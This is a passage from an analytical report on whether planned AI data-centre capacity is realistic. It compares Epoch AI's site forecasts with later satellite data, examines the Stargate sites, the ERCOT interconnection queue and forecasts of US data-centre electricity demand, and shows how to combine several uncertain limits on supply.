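Cleanview's satellite analysis also indicates that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026. Cleanview draws a lesson about power from the fact that Amazon's campus, which uses the grid, beat Abilene, whose developer had built a gas plant to save time. Colossus 2 weakens that argument because it relied on gas turbines and was faster than either, though it also started with an existing building. The three sites differ in developer, design and power supply, so comparing them can't show which of these made the difference.

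Epoch AI estimates that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At these rates, power multiplies by 2.3 a year and computing capacity by 3.3, so computing per watt improves by 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI found for AI chips.

At the end of November, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Colossus 2's capacity to 1,246 MW, which moved it ahead of New Carlisle. If the record capacity for a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 4.2 GW in May 2028. But Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site now under construction, is due to have only 2.3 GW by then. Based on the sites in the database, the record's growth is therefore about to slow to one doubling every 20 months.

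A company that matched the pace of Colossus 2 could start a new campus in early 2027 and open the first gigawatt by the middle of 2028. Epoch AI wouldn't list the site until work began. To have a single 4 GW campus in 2028, a company would need to start construction at that scale within months.

### How forecasts from November 2025 turned out

Epoch AI also forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those forecasts with its later data. It draws on the pages for the three sites above, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and, for Meta's campus in Ohio, *Meta Prometheus* and the late-November update. Where Epoch AI gives only IT power, the range for facility power assumes a PUE of 1.2–1.4.

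| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, "borderline" | 0.76–0.89 GW, complete | Not expected to reach it |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81–0.95 GW at end of November | More than 6 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

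None of the five sites reached 1 GW by the date Epoch AI forecast, although it had satellite images and permits and was looking only two to eight months ahead. Some of the error came from misjudging the sites rather than from slow building. Epoch AI misjudged the size of Fairwater Atlanta. In April it learned that several buildings it had counted at Prometheus weren't for AI, and it cut its estimate of that campus's final computing capacity by a sixth. The other three sites were two to four months late. Five sites are a small sample, but they suggest adding about four months to an independent forecast for a site that is well under way.

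Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin to be operating in March 2026, and Microsoft announced on 16 April that it was. The forecast completion date has slipped further, from September 2027 to May 2028. This partly reflects a new plan, because by May 2026 Microsoft had replaced the original layout of the second area with a nine-building design.

Little is certain about sites further from completion, such as Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Hyperion in January 2028 and gave no date for the whole campus. A year later, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2,064 MW of IT power there in the last quarter of 2029. No computers are running there yet, so nobody can say whether the first-phase forecast was right.

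### Abilene's promised 1.2 gigawatts

heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that OpenAI, Oracle and their partners planned to finish all eight Abilene buildings, with a total power of 1.2 GW, by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW for November. Someone who compared the two numbers would conclude that almost a third of the campus was missing.

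The 824 MW is IT power, at 103 MW for each of eight buildings. Epoch AI compared six sources of evidence on Abilene's total power, including its substations, cooling units and gas turbines. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of facility power. The total for eight buildings is 1.18 GW, which is the promised size.

Abilene's schedule slipped. At the end of June 2026, at most four buildings were running, or about 0.59 GW of the 1.2 GW. On 10 September Oracle said it had delivered six, with 618 MW of IT power, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's estimate of November for those two is based on how long an earlier building took to go from a similar stage to operation. If that is right, Abilene reached full size about four months late.

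The promised number of chips can also be misread. According to heise online, the finished campus would hold 400,000 GB200 boards, or 800,000 Blackwell chips, which would leave only about 1,500 watts of facility power per chip. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building, or 400,000 for the campus. At 147 MW per building, that is 2,940 watts per chip. Double-counting of this kind is common because Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that companies quoting a number of GB200s usually mean single chips.

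A data centre can still go offline after it opens. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter.

### The other Stargate sites

In April 2026 Epoch AI counted seven American Stargate sites with more than 9 GW of planned facility power. That count doesn't include the later plan for Pike County, Ohio. The table combines the survey with newer information from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*.

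| Site | Planned GW | Latest reported state | Completion, as projected in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Six buildings delivered by September, eight estimated in November | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | First roof under way in April | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Foundations in February | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | First building framed in March; no computers running in July | Late 2028 |
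| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Two buildings about half roofed | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations in March | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared in February | Unknown |

Only Abilene is operating, so about an eighth of the planned capacity exists nearly two years after the White House announcement. The 2028 dates are still plausible because work on the five large unfinished sites began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which gives them roughly 33 to 39 months, and Abilene took 29. The margin is smaller than it appears for the Shackelford County and New Mexico sites, since each is nearly twice Abilene's size.

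Plans can also pass from one company to another. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over a 900 MW site next door. Those 900 MW should be excluded from OpenAI's total at Abilene but still counted in forecasts of demand on the Texas grid.

### Did half of 2026's data centres slip?

Early in 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 16 GW of data-centre capacity due to open worldwide that year. It found only about 5 GW under construction and expected 30–50% of the total to be delayed, after 26% was delayed in 2025. On 1 April Bloomberg used Sightline's American figures in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. Other outlets soon turned the story into a claim that developers had delayed or cancelled half of the year's American data centres.

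In June, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis replied in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They give Sightline's US count as roughly 12 GW due in 2026, with about 5 GW under construction. They object that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction on sites they were building for themselves, and that developers who build for tenants had many more gigawatts under way. They think Sightline had probably followed large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed.

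Another objection is that many of the missing projects were never going to open in 2026. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. APR Energy announced in June 2025 that the first phase of a 400 MW campus in Texas would begin early in 2026, though it was still looking for a customer and a developer. Cloudburst promised 50 MW by the third quarter of 2026 from a planned 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, but some public estimates treated the full 1.2 GW as due that year. SemiAnalysis schedules projects this uncertain for 2028 or later, or leaves them out.

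SemiAnalysis accepts that real projects run late. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, starting with 25 MW in July. About 25 MW was running in December and 50 MW early in 2026. Core Scientific, building for CoreWeave, promised 250 MW by the end of 2025. A satellite image from late October showed several of its buildings in Denton, Texas, without chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients of a delay. Epoch AI lists Denton at 67 MW at the end of 2025 and 262 MW in July 2026.

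Much of the disagreement is about what to compare progress with. Sightline used the dates that developers had announced. SemiAnalysis used its own forecast, which had already moved doubtful projects to later years, and reported that its year-end figures had changed by about 1% for the cloud companies' own sites and less than 5% for rented ones. Half of the announced capacity could be delayed without changing that forecast. A stable forecast can also be inaccurate, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis doesn't publish its model. Knuhtsen and colleagues blame careless AI-written databases for the headline, but they give no evidence that Sightline's database was one of them.

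Epoch AI's site-by-site data can settle part of this. Its estimates for American sites add up to about 7.5 GW of new IT power between January and the end of November 2026, or nearly 10 GW of facility power at the database's overall ratio of 1.3. More than 6 GW of that IT power, or about 8 GW of facility power, opened after Bloomberg's article. Nearly all of those buildings must have been under construction when the article appeared, so 5 GW was far too low a count of American construction. Some of the autumn openings are estimates, but removing all of them wouldn't close the gap. The total also leaves out most ordinary data centres and many AI ones.

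These figures don't show how many of the projects on Sightline's list slipped. Finding out would require following that list to the end of December, and the share could still fall within 30–50%. SynMax, another firm that uses satellite images, found signs of delay at about 40% of the AI sites it studied. It expected major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others to miss their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*. The companies denied it. Delays of that length are plausible given Epoch AI's record. But a building that slips from March to July still opens in 2026, so widespread delays are compatible with a record year of construction. The claim that half the projects were cancelled was wrong, though projects probably did often run several months late.

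### The New Mexico campus and its pipeline

Oracle's Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which STACK Infrastructure is developing, is a stronger example of delay because it has a customer, a builder and plenty of money. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver capacity to the customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

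The original design used two gas-turbine plants. The developer applied for two permits, with NOx limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year, to stay under the 250-ton threshold for full federal review. In December 2025 state regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. By March the regulators had received more than 7,000 comments, ordered a public hearing and postponed their decision from April to July. The developer also hadn't secured all of the turbines, and one application described a mixture of two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

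Oracle withdrew both applications in April and switched to fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. That solved most of the air-permit problem, but the fuel cells still need gas, and the site has no pipeline. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to start deliveries on 15 August 2026 and had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast-track approval. In March the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In April FERC staff objected that the state's historic-preservation office hadn't signed off. Transwestern missed the deadline for resolving that objection, and in May FERC began a full review, including an analysis of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern has told FERC that no workable alternative exists.

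None of these obstacles is physical. The planned pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, which is 4.9 GW of chemical energy. Fuel cells can turn half of that into electricity, enough to reach the planned 2.45 GW. The cooling and chips are ordinary. The same design could go ahead if the land office reversed its decision, and OpenAI can use other sites during the legal dispute if it doesn't.

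The 2029 date is one firm's forecast from June. In early November, Epoch AI still listed the campus for completion in 2028, with 1,750 MW of IT power. Cleanview thought in June that the dispute could delay the campus by years. Unless the campus gets gas or another source of power, Oracle's date of the first half of 2027 is the hardest of the three to defend.

### Telling a real project from an empty one

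Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as more than speculation once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. They also look for orders for equipment with long lead times, because manufacturers ask for money in advance. Buyers of on-site power systems now typically pay 10–15% upfront to hold a place in the queue. The table adds two signs from the cases above.

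| Sign | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A purchase, long lease or exclusive agreement | A named county |
| Power | A signed grid connection, or generators with a gas contract | A place in a grid queue |
| Permits | Final approval | An application under review |
| Equipment | Orders with deposits paid | A list of possible suppliers |
| Customer | A signed tenant | A search for partners |
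| Construction | Roofs, chillers and a substation | Cleared land |

The developer's record matters too. Nebius's partner had never built a data centre in the United States when it promised to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Delivery took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

Two of the three signs are enough to take a project seriously, but not to believe its planned opening date. The New Mexico campus has land, a tenant and foundations, but it can't open without gas. A reader can estimate a more realistic date from whichever missing item will take longest.

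Satellite images provide a second check on the date. At New Carlisle, the first 16 buildings took about 22 months to go from early foundations to full operation. At that pace, a similar group of buildings with early foundations in December 2026 would be fully operating in about October 2028. Colossus 2 had its first chips running less than eight months after land clearing began, but it had an existing building to put them in. If the latest image of a site shows bare earth, a developer promising a gigawatt there by the end of 2027 would have to build faster than anyone did at the three sites that have reached a gigawatt so far.

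## Forecast error and how to combine several uncertain limits

Satellite images can show whether a campus will open next year, but most of the data centres planned for 2030 don't exist yet. To test those plans, readers have to rely on forecasts of demand and supply. Some past forecasts have been far too high and others far too low.

### A forecast of half the grid

In May 1999 Forbes published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills arguing that the Internet would need a lot more coal. They estimated that the Internet already used 8% of American electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used 13%. They thought the digital economy could be using half the grid's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the long email argument that followed.

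Huber and Mills multiplied the number of devices by an estimate of each one's electricity use. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts. Energy researchers replied in a letter to Forbes that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. An office PC, monitor and printer averaged 60 watts over the year, because people switched them off or let them sleep. The researchers also objected that Huber and Mills had counted twice as many business PCs as there were.

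The most thorough rebuttals came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research lab. *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999) replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data, which cut the estimate of the Internet's share of American electricity use by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1%. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) put the share for all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3%, even counting the electricity used to manufacture it.

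Mills told Congress that much of the digital economy's electricity was counted in official statistics under "other", a category of more than 300 TWh a year. Koomey replied that nearly two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers. National demand had also grown more slowly since the Internet took off, at 2.1% a year after 1995 compared with 2.6% in the decade before.

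Koomey acknowledged that national statistics would take several more years to settle the question. But readers could reject the forecast before 2009 because its figures for 1998 were already wrong. Anyone could have checked the 1,000-watt figure with a meter.

### Flat demand, then a tripling

American data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, with little growth, according to a Berkeley Lab summary that Green Risks (2026) reprints. That was about 1.5% of the country's electricity. Data centres are only part of the digital economy, but nothing suggests that the whole of it used anywhere near half of the country's electricity. Computing grew quickly in those years, but more efficient equipment offset nearly all of the extra electricity demand.

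In 2016 Berkeley Lab forecast that data centres' electricity demand would stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*. Demand then tripled, and Smith and colleagues at the same laboratory estimate that it reached 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity. AI servers caused much of the increase, and few people in 2016 expected to need so many. Someone who had concluded from Mills's mistake that computing never uses much electricity would have been wrong by a factor of three within eight years.

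Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, close to the 13% that Mills claimed for all computing three decades earlier. One state, Virginia, may even reach the "half of the grid" that he and Huber projected. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues estimate in *Powering Intelligence* that data centres will use 39–57% of the state's electricity by 2030.

Today's forecasts have a firmer starting point than Mills's did. Several organisations have separately estimated that American data centres used about 150–200 TWh in 2023, though they disagree about how fast this use will grow.

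### Why forecasts for 2030 differ

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has barely changed its forecast of how much electricity data centres will use worldwide in 2030. Its forecast was 945 TWh in April 2025, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), and 950 TWh a year later, in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Other forecasters have raised theirs sharply. EPRI's latest range for the United States is 60% higher than its 2024 range, Energy Central reports. S&P Global (2026) says its analysts at 451 Research raised their 2030 forecast of data centres' grid demand from 117 GW to 183 GW in ten months. In *The Rise of AI*, the National Center for Energy Analytics forecasts that AI will require at least 75 GW of new generation by 2030, and possibly 100 GW.

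| Forecaster | Area | Data-centre use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 | World | 950 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 | United States | about 430 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | United States | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| EPRI, 2026 | United States | about 390–800 TWh |

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between their forecast and the IEA's mainly to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy. Those purchases are hard to predict. The market researchers who supply Berkeley Lab's data have cut their forecast of chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their forecast of revenue, because buyers are choosing fewer, more powerful chips. Multiplying the old number of chips by the new chips' power would greatly overestimate electricity demand.

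Assumptions about how hard the chips work affect the forecast even more. The central forecast assumes that AI servers draw 20% of their rated power when idle and that those serving users run at 20% of their computing capability in 2030. If both figures were 30%, data centres would use 782 TWh instead of 649. If chips lasted four years instead of five, the total would be 590 TWh.

The Berkeley Lab and IEA forecasts are hard to reconcile. If the world uses 950 TWh in 2030 and the United States uses 649 TWh, all other countries combined would use about 300 TWh. They used about 220 TWh in 2024, so their demand would grow by only 5% a year, compared with 22% in the United States.

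The IEA's figure is probably too low. The agency expects electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year, although it rose by 50% in 2025. The agency argues that bottlenecks make faster growth less likely in the near term, and expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

Chip output allows a rough check. At Smith and colleagues' growth rate, American data centres would use about 285 TWh in 2026. If the world kept making 33 GW of AI chips a year and half went to American sites, the country would add about 66 GW in four years. At 50–70% of full load, those chips would use another 290–405 TWh, for a total of 575–690 TWh before subtracting retired equipment. The total would be 430 TWh only if the new chips averaged a quarter of full load or the United States got far fewer of them.

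Even so, a forecast that can rise by more than half in ten months should have a wide margin of error. A reasonable range would be two-thirds to one and a half times the central Berkeley Lab figure, or about 430–970 TWh. A plan that works only near one end of that range is doubtful but not impossible.

### Requests for power that nobody may use

Some demand forecasts start from the amount of power that developers have requested. This total can be far higher than real demand when requests cost little to file. A developer that wants one 1 GW campus may ask five utilities for power and build wherever it can get connected earliest. If three developers competing for the same tenant each do this, 1 GW of real demand becomes 15 GW of requests.

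Texas is the extreme case. At the end of 2024, large users had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, for 63 GW. The total rose to 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and to about 410 GW by April 2026, according to Billo's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) to ERCOT's board. ERCOT's *Assessing The Grid* (2026) puts it at 474 GW in June, about 90% of it for data centres. The April total was nearly five times the most that all of ERCOT's customers had ever used at once, which was 85.5 GW according to a June summary by ERCOT (2026).

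Billo, an ERCOT vice-president, has warned that the headline total is much less informative than it appears, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* shows why by breaking down a slightly different total, 445.8 GW, from ERCOT's monthly report for April.

| Stage of the request | GW |
|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 |
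| Under review | 93.7 |
| Met the planning requirements | 22 |
| Approved to switch on but not yet running | 3.2 |
| Running | 5.9 |

Only 1.3% of the total was running. A forecast for 2028 could reasonably start with the last three rows, which add up to 31 GW, and then include part of the 94 GW under review. It should give very little weight to the 321 GW.

Charging for requests can reveal how many developers are serious. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests to the utility fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The remaining projects could still fail, but their developers were willing to risk money on them.

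Texas requires less security, and no published total yet shows a similar fall. Enverus, an energy data company, reports that developers had to post $50,000 per megawatt by mid-July 2026 to enter Batch Zero, the first group of requests that ERCOT will study together. That is $50 million for a 1 GW campus, or about 0.1% of its cost. Enverus estimated that 55 projects totalling 21.7 GW would enter. At the end of July, however, ERCOT (2026) counted about 205 GW as eligible. ERCOT based this figure on completed studies, so the total may include developers that will not go ahead.

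Political decisions have since made it harder to isolate the effect of the charge. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the whole queue, which delayed Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The state's regulators also adopted new connection rules but dropped a proposed non-refundable fee (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

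Even some power companies say the totals are too high. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, chief executive of Vistra, blaming speculative developers for inflated queues across the country, especially in Texas. Burke's comment is more credible because Vistra sells electricity and would benefit if investors expected more demand.

### Taking the smallest of several limits

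A plan for 2030 also depends on several kinds of supply, each with its own uncertain forecast. In 2024 Epoch AI published a useful model for combining such forecasts. Epoch examined how large a single AI training run could be in 2030 if the computing used for the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year. It estimated four limits separately and converted each into the number of arithmetic operations a run could use.

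| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many campuses | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Tokens are the words and word fragments in training text, or the equivalent pieces of images and sound. Latency limits a run because some steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish, however many chips are available.

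The smallest of these limits is the binding constraint:

largest run = smallest of (power limit, chip limit, data limit, latency limit)

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as many operations as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, and would need about 6 GW of power. Epoch AI expected developers to reach the limit on power first, then the limit on chips.

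The range for power across many campuses shows how the method works. Epoch AI estimated that American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024 and that growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 GW by 2030. It expected ordinary computing to need 60 GW, which left 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, or about 8 GW. Epoch AI then varied the growth rates and starting capacity to get the range of 2–45 GW.

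When combining these ranges, taking the smallest central estimate as the overall limit is too optimistic. Suppose the central estimates for power and chips both allow a run of the same size, so each has a 50% chance of being high enough. If the two are independent, the chance that both are high enough is only 25%. A better method is to draw a random value from each range, keep the smallest, and repeat this thousands of times. The results show how likely a run of each size is to be feasible.

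This matters most where ranges overlap, as they do for power and chips. Latency hardly affects the answer, because even the lowest estimate of the latency limit is above the highest estimate of the power limit.

### How the 2024 estimates have turned out

Epoch AI's estimate of 1–5 GW for a single campus in 2030 has held up well. Three American sites passed 1 GW during 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. A 5 GW campus by 2030 would still require a developer to build much faster than anyone has so far.

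Epoch AI's central estimate for American AI as a whole, 30 GW in 2030, was too low. Buyers worldwide had already bought about 30 GW of AI chips by the end of 2025. If half of the world's AI chips go to American sites, the country will probably reach 30 GW in 2027. Epoch AI derived AI's share from growth rates for the whole data-centre industry, much as London Economics International underestimated AI chips by using growth rates for all semiconductors. Both estimates were low because AI was growing much faster than either industry.

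It is less clear whether Epoch AI was right that power would run short before chips. Developers struggle to get grid connections, but shortages of packaging and then of high-bandwidth memory have also limited chip output. Either power or chips could be the tighter limit in 2027. Epoch AI also thought that a company could add large new power supplies with three to five years' notice, which is now optimistic for gas turbines, though less so for gas engines. Construction and chip sales can't be used to test its estimates for data and latency.

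### Longer waits at larger scale

In a later article, Epoch AI argued that growth will slow because larger projects take longer. It estimated the lead time at several levels of investment.

| What a company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
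| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. Investors don't know how much money larger AI systems will make, so Epoch AI expects them to build in stages and check the returns from one stage before paying for the next. A longer lead time delays those returns, and so delays the next investment decision. OpenAI's spending on computing was growing about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025, a pace that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

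So far, companies have avoided much of this delay. The first three gigawatt campuses took 1.3 to 2.4 years, mostly at or below the low end of the estimate for very large data centres. Companies have also ordered chips and started new sites before the previous ones earned anything. The IEA puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. The argument for delay is stronger for the end of the decade, when further growth will depend on new chip factories. Epoch AI itself says the effect could be smaller, perhaps four extra months per tenfold increase.

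### Three limits at 70%

Forecasters often have only a rough probability for each limit. Suppose a plan for 2030 needs power, chips and construction workers, and each has a 70% chance of being sufficient. The chance that all three are sufficient depends on how they are correlated.

| How the three limits are related | Chance that all three permit the plan |
|---|---|
| They always move together | 70% |
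| They share the effects of a boom or slump | 43% |
| They are independent | 34% |
| They never fail at the same time | 10% |

If three limits each have a 70% chance of being sufficient and are independent, the chance that all three are sufficient is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If they are always sufficient or insufficient together, the chance is 70%.

The second row assumes that a boom and a slump are equally likely. Each limit has a 90% chance of being sufficient in the boom and a 50% chance in the slump, so each still has a 70% chance overall. The chance that all three are sufficient is 73% in the boom (0.9³) and 12.5% in the slump (0.5³), which averages to 43%.

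In practice, limits on power, chips and workers may move together because money can ease all three shortages. The IEA notes that data-centre investment has grown too large for companies to fund from their own resources. If lenders lost confidence, developers would order fewer turbines, chipmakers would postpone new factories and builders would train fewer electricians.

A shortage of one input can also make a shortage of another less likely. If memory makers produce fewer chips than expected, for example, data centres will need less electricity. The last row shows the extreme case, in which each limit fails 30% of the time and no two fail together, so one of them fails 90% of the time.

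Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can make almost any plan look hopeless. A critic who divides a project into ten steps and gives each a 90% chance gets only 35% for the whole, even if a capable developer is likely to complete all ten. To avoid this, the critic should estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, a developer that has already obtained power, permits and a tenant has a better than average chance of obtaining chips.

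Smith and colleagues get their range of 521–843 TWh by pushing every uncertain assumption in the same direction, which they acknowledge is unlikely. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. The main assumptions that could lower the forecast do so by 10.8% and 9.1%, which combine to 14%. Those that could raise it do so by 20.6% and 2.4%, which combine to 21%. That gives a narrower range of about 560–780 TWh. If the errors are independent, this range is better for judging what is likely. The wider range is still better for checking whether a grid could cope with the worst case.

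### Why limits loosen when prices rise

Most limits on supply depend on what buyers will pay, a relationship that economists call a supply curve. In 1984 the energy analyst Amory Lovins said that the long-run supply curve for electricity was flat. In the 1999 dispute, Huber and Mills quoted him as if he had predicted that demand would stop growing. Lovins replied that he had been describing the cost of supplying more electricity, which need not rise as output grows.

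The supply of AI's inputs responds little to higher prices at first, but more over time. Within a few months, higher prices mainly move existing supplies from one buyer to another. Within a year or two, they bring in more chip-packaging equipment and substitutes such as gas engines in place of turbines. New chip factories take longer. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, but manufacturers could not expand nearly as fast, so buyers now face longer waits.

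A forecast that treats today's supply as a ceiling becomes less reliable the further ahead the date it covers. Because AI companies can outbid most other buyers, someone who says that a shortage will stop a plan should explain why suppliers could not produce enough by the deadline even at two or three times the current price. When the deadline is a year away, often nobody can make the equipment in time, but that is much harder to argue for 2030.

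### Can the United States build more than 50 gigawatts by 2030?

Jigar Shah, a former head of the US Department of Energy's loan office, said in spring 2026 that developers could add at most 50 GW of data centres by 2030. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Is Making ‘Empty Promises’ on 500 Gigawatts of Data Centers*, contrasts this with about 500 GW of announced plans. If Shah meant the end of 2030, his limit averages about 10.7 GW a year over the 56 months from May 2026.

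The table extends several annual rates over those 56 months. The first two rows come from Epoch AI's estimates for American AI sites that opened between April and November 2026.

| What the rate measures | GW a year | Total by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, IT power | 9 | 42 |
| The same sites, facility power | 12 | 56 |
| Grid connections, Smith and colleagues' average for 2024–2030 | 17.4 | 81 |
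| All new data centres, SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 | 21 | 98 |

Only the first row stays below 50 GW, and it leaves out most ordinary data centres and many AI ones. None of the rows includes any speed-up in construction. Even in 2024, SemiAnalysis expected North American data centres to add about 12 GW of IT power in one year, from 36 to 48 GW. Shah's ceiling also equals the 50 GW of growth in Epoch AI's 2024 central estimate, and AI has grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed in that estimate.

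The strongest argument for Shah's figure is based on electricity. SemiAnalysis expects the American grid to add roughly 70 GW of accredited capacity from 2027 to 2030. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres will account for a third of the growth in electricity use between 2024 and 2030, and a third of 70 GW is about 23 GW. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15–27 GW of data-centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Together, the grid and on-site gas plants could support about 38–50 GW.

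But that total doesn't include the tens of gigawatts that data centres might gain by cutting their use for a few hours a year. AI companies could also outbid other users for more than a third of the new supply. The one-third figure may itself be too low, because it depends on a grid forecast in which all other demand grows by 24% in six years. The IEA's on-site estimate is also cautious, given that developers have already ordered 75 GW of equipment, but it reflects real obstacles. Only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building, and a reliable plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses.

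Shah's ceiling is therefore probably too low for data-centre capacity. It would be easier to defend if he meant average electricity use. In Smith and colleagues' central forecast, American data centres will draw about 41 GW more on average in 2030 than in 2026.

Shah has a much stronger case for dismissing the 500 GW. Suppose that world output of AI chips rose steadily from 33 GW a year at the end of 2026 to 200 GW a year in 2030, about the most that the expected number of EUV machines could support. Chipmakers would produce about 460 GW of chips in those four years, so American data centres could not reach 500 GW even if they bought every chip.

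## The tests applied to three company plans

SpaceX wants to add at least 6–8 GW of AI computing on the ground in 2027. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wants 250 GW by 2033. Outsiders can already count some of the sites, chips and generators that the two 2027 plans need, but the 2033 goal depends mostly on factories that nobody has started building.

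Financing is another test of these plans, because a developer pays for chips and generators months before customers pay to use them. In the meantime, it needs cash, loans or credit from suppliers. Lenders can provide money much faster than factories can supply turbines, but they can stop lending just as quickly.

### What SpaceX has promised for 2027

On SpaceX's August call, Musk said he expected more than 2 GW of computing at the end of 2026 and a total closer to 10 GW than 5 GW a year later, according to the company's transcript (SpaceX, 2026). Starting from 2 GW, SpaceX would have to add more than 5.5 GW in 2027 to pass the 7.5 GW midpoint, or 8 GW to reach 10 GW. In SemiAnalysis's *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimated the additions at 6–8 GW and judged that SpaceX was on track for about 10 GW by the end of 2027.

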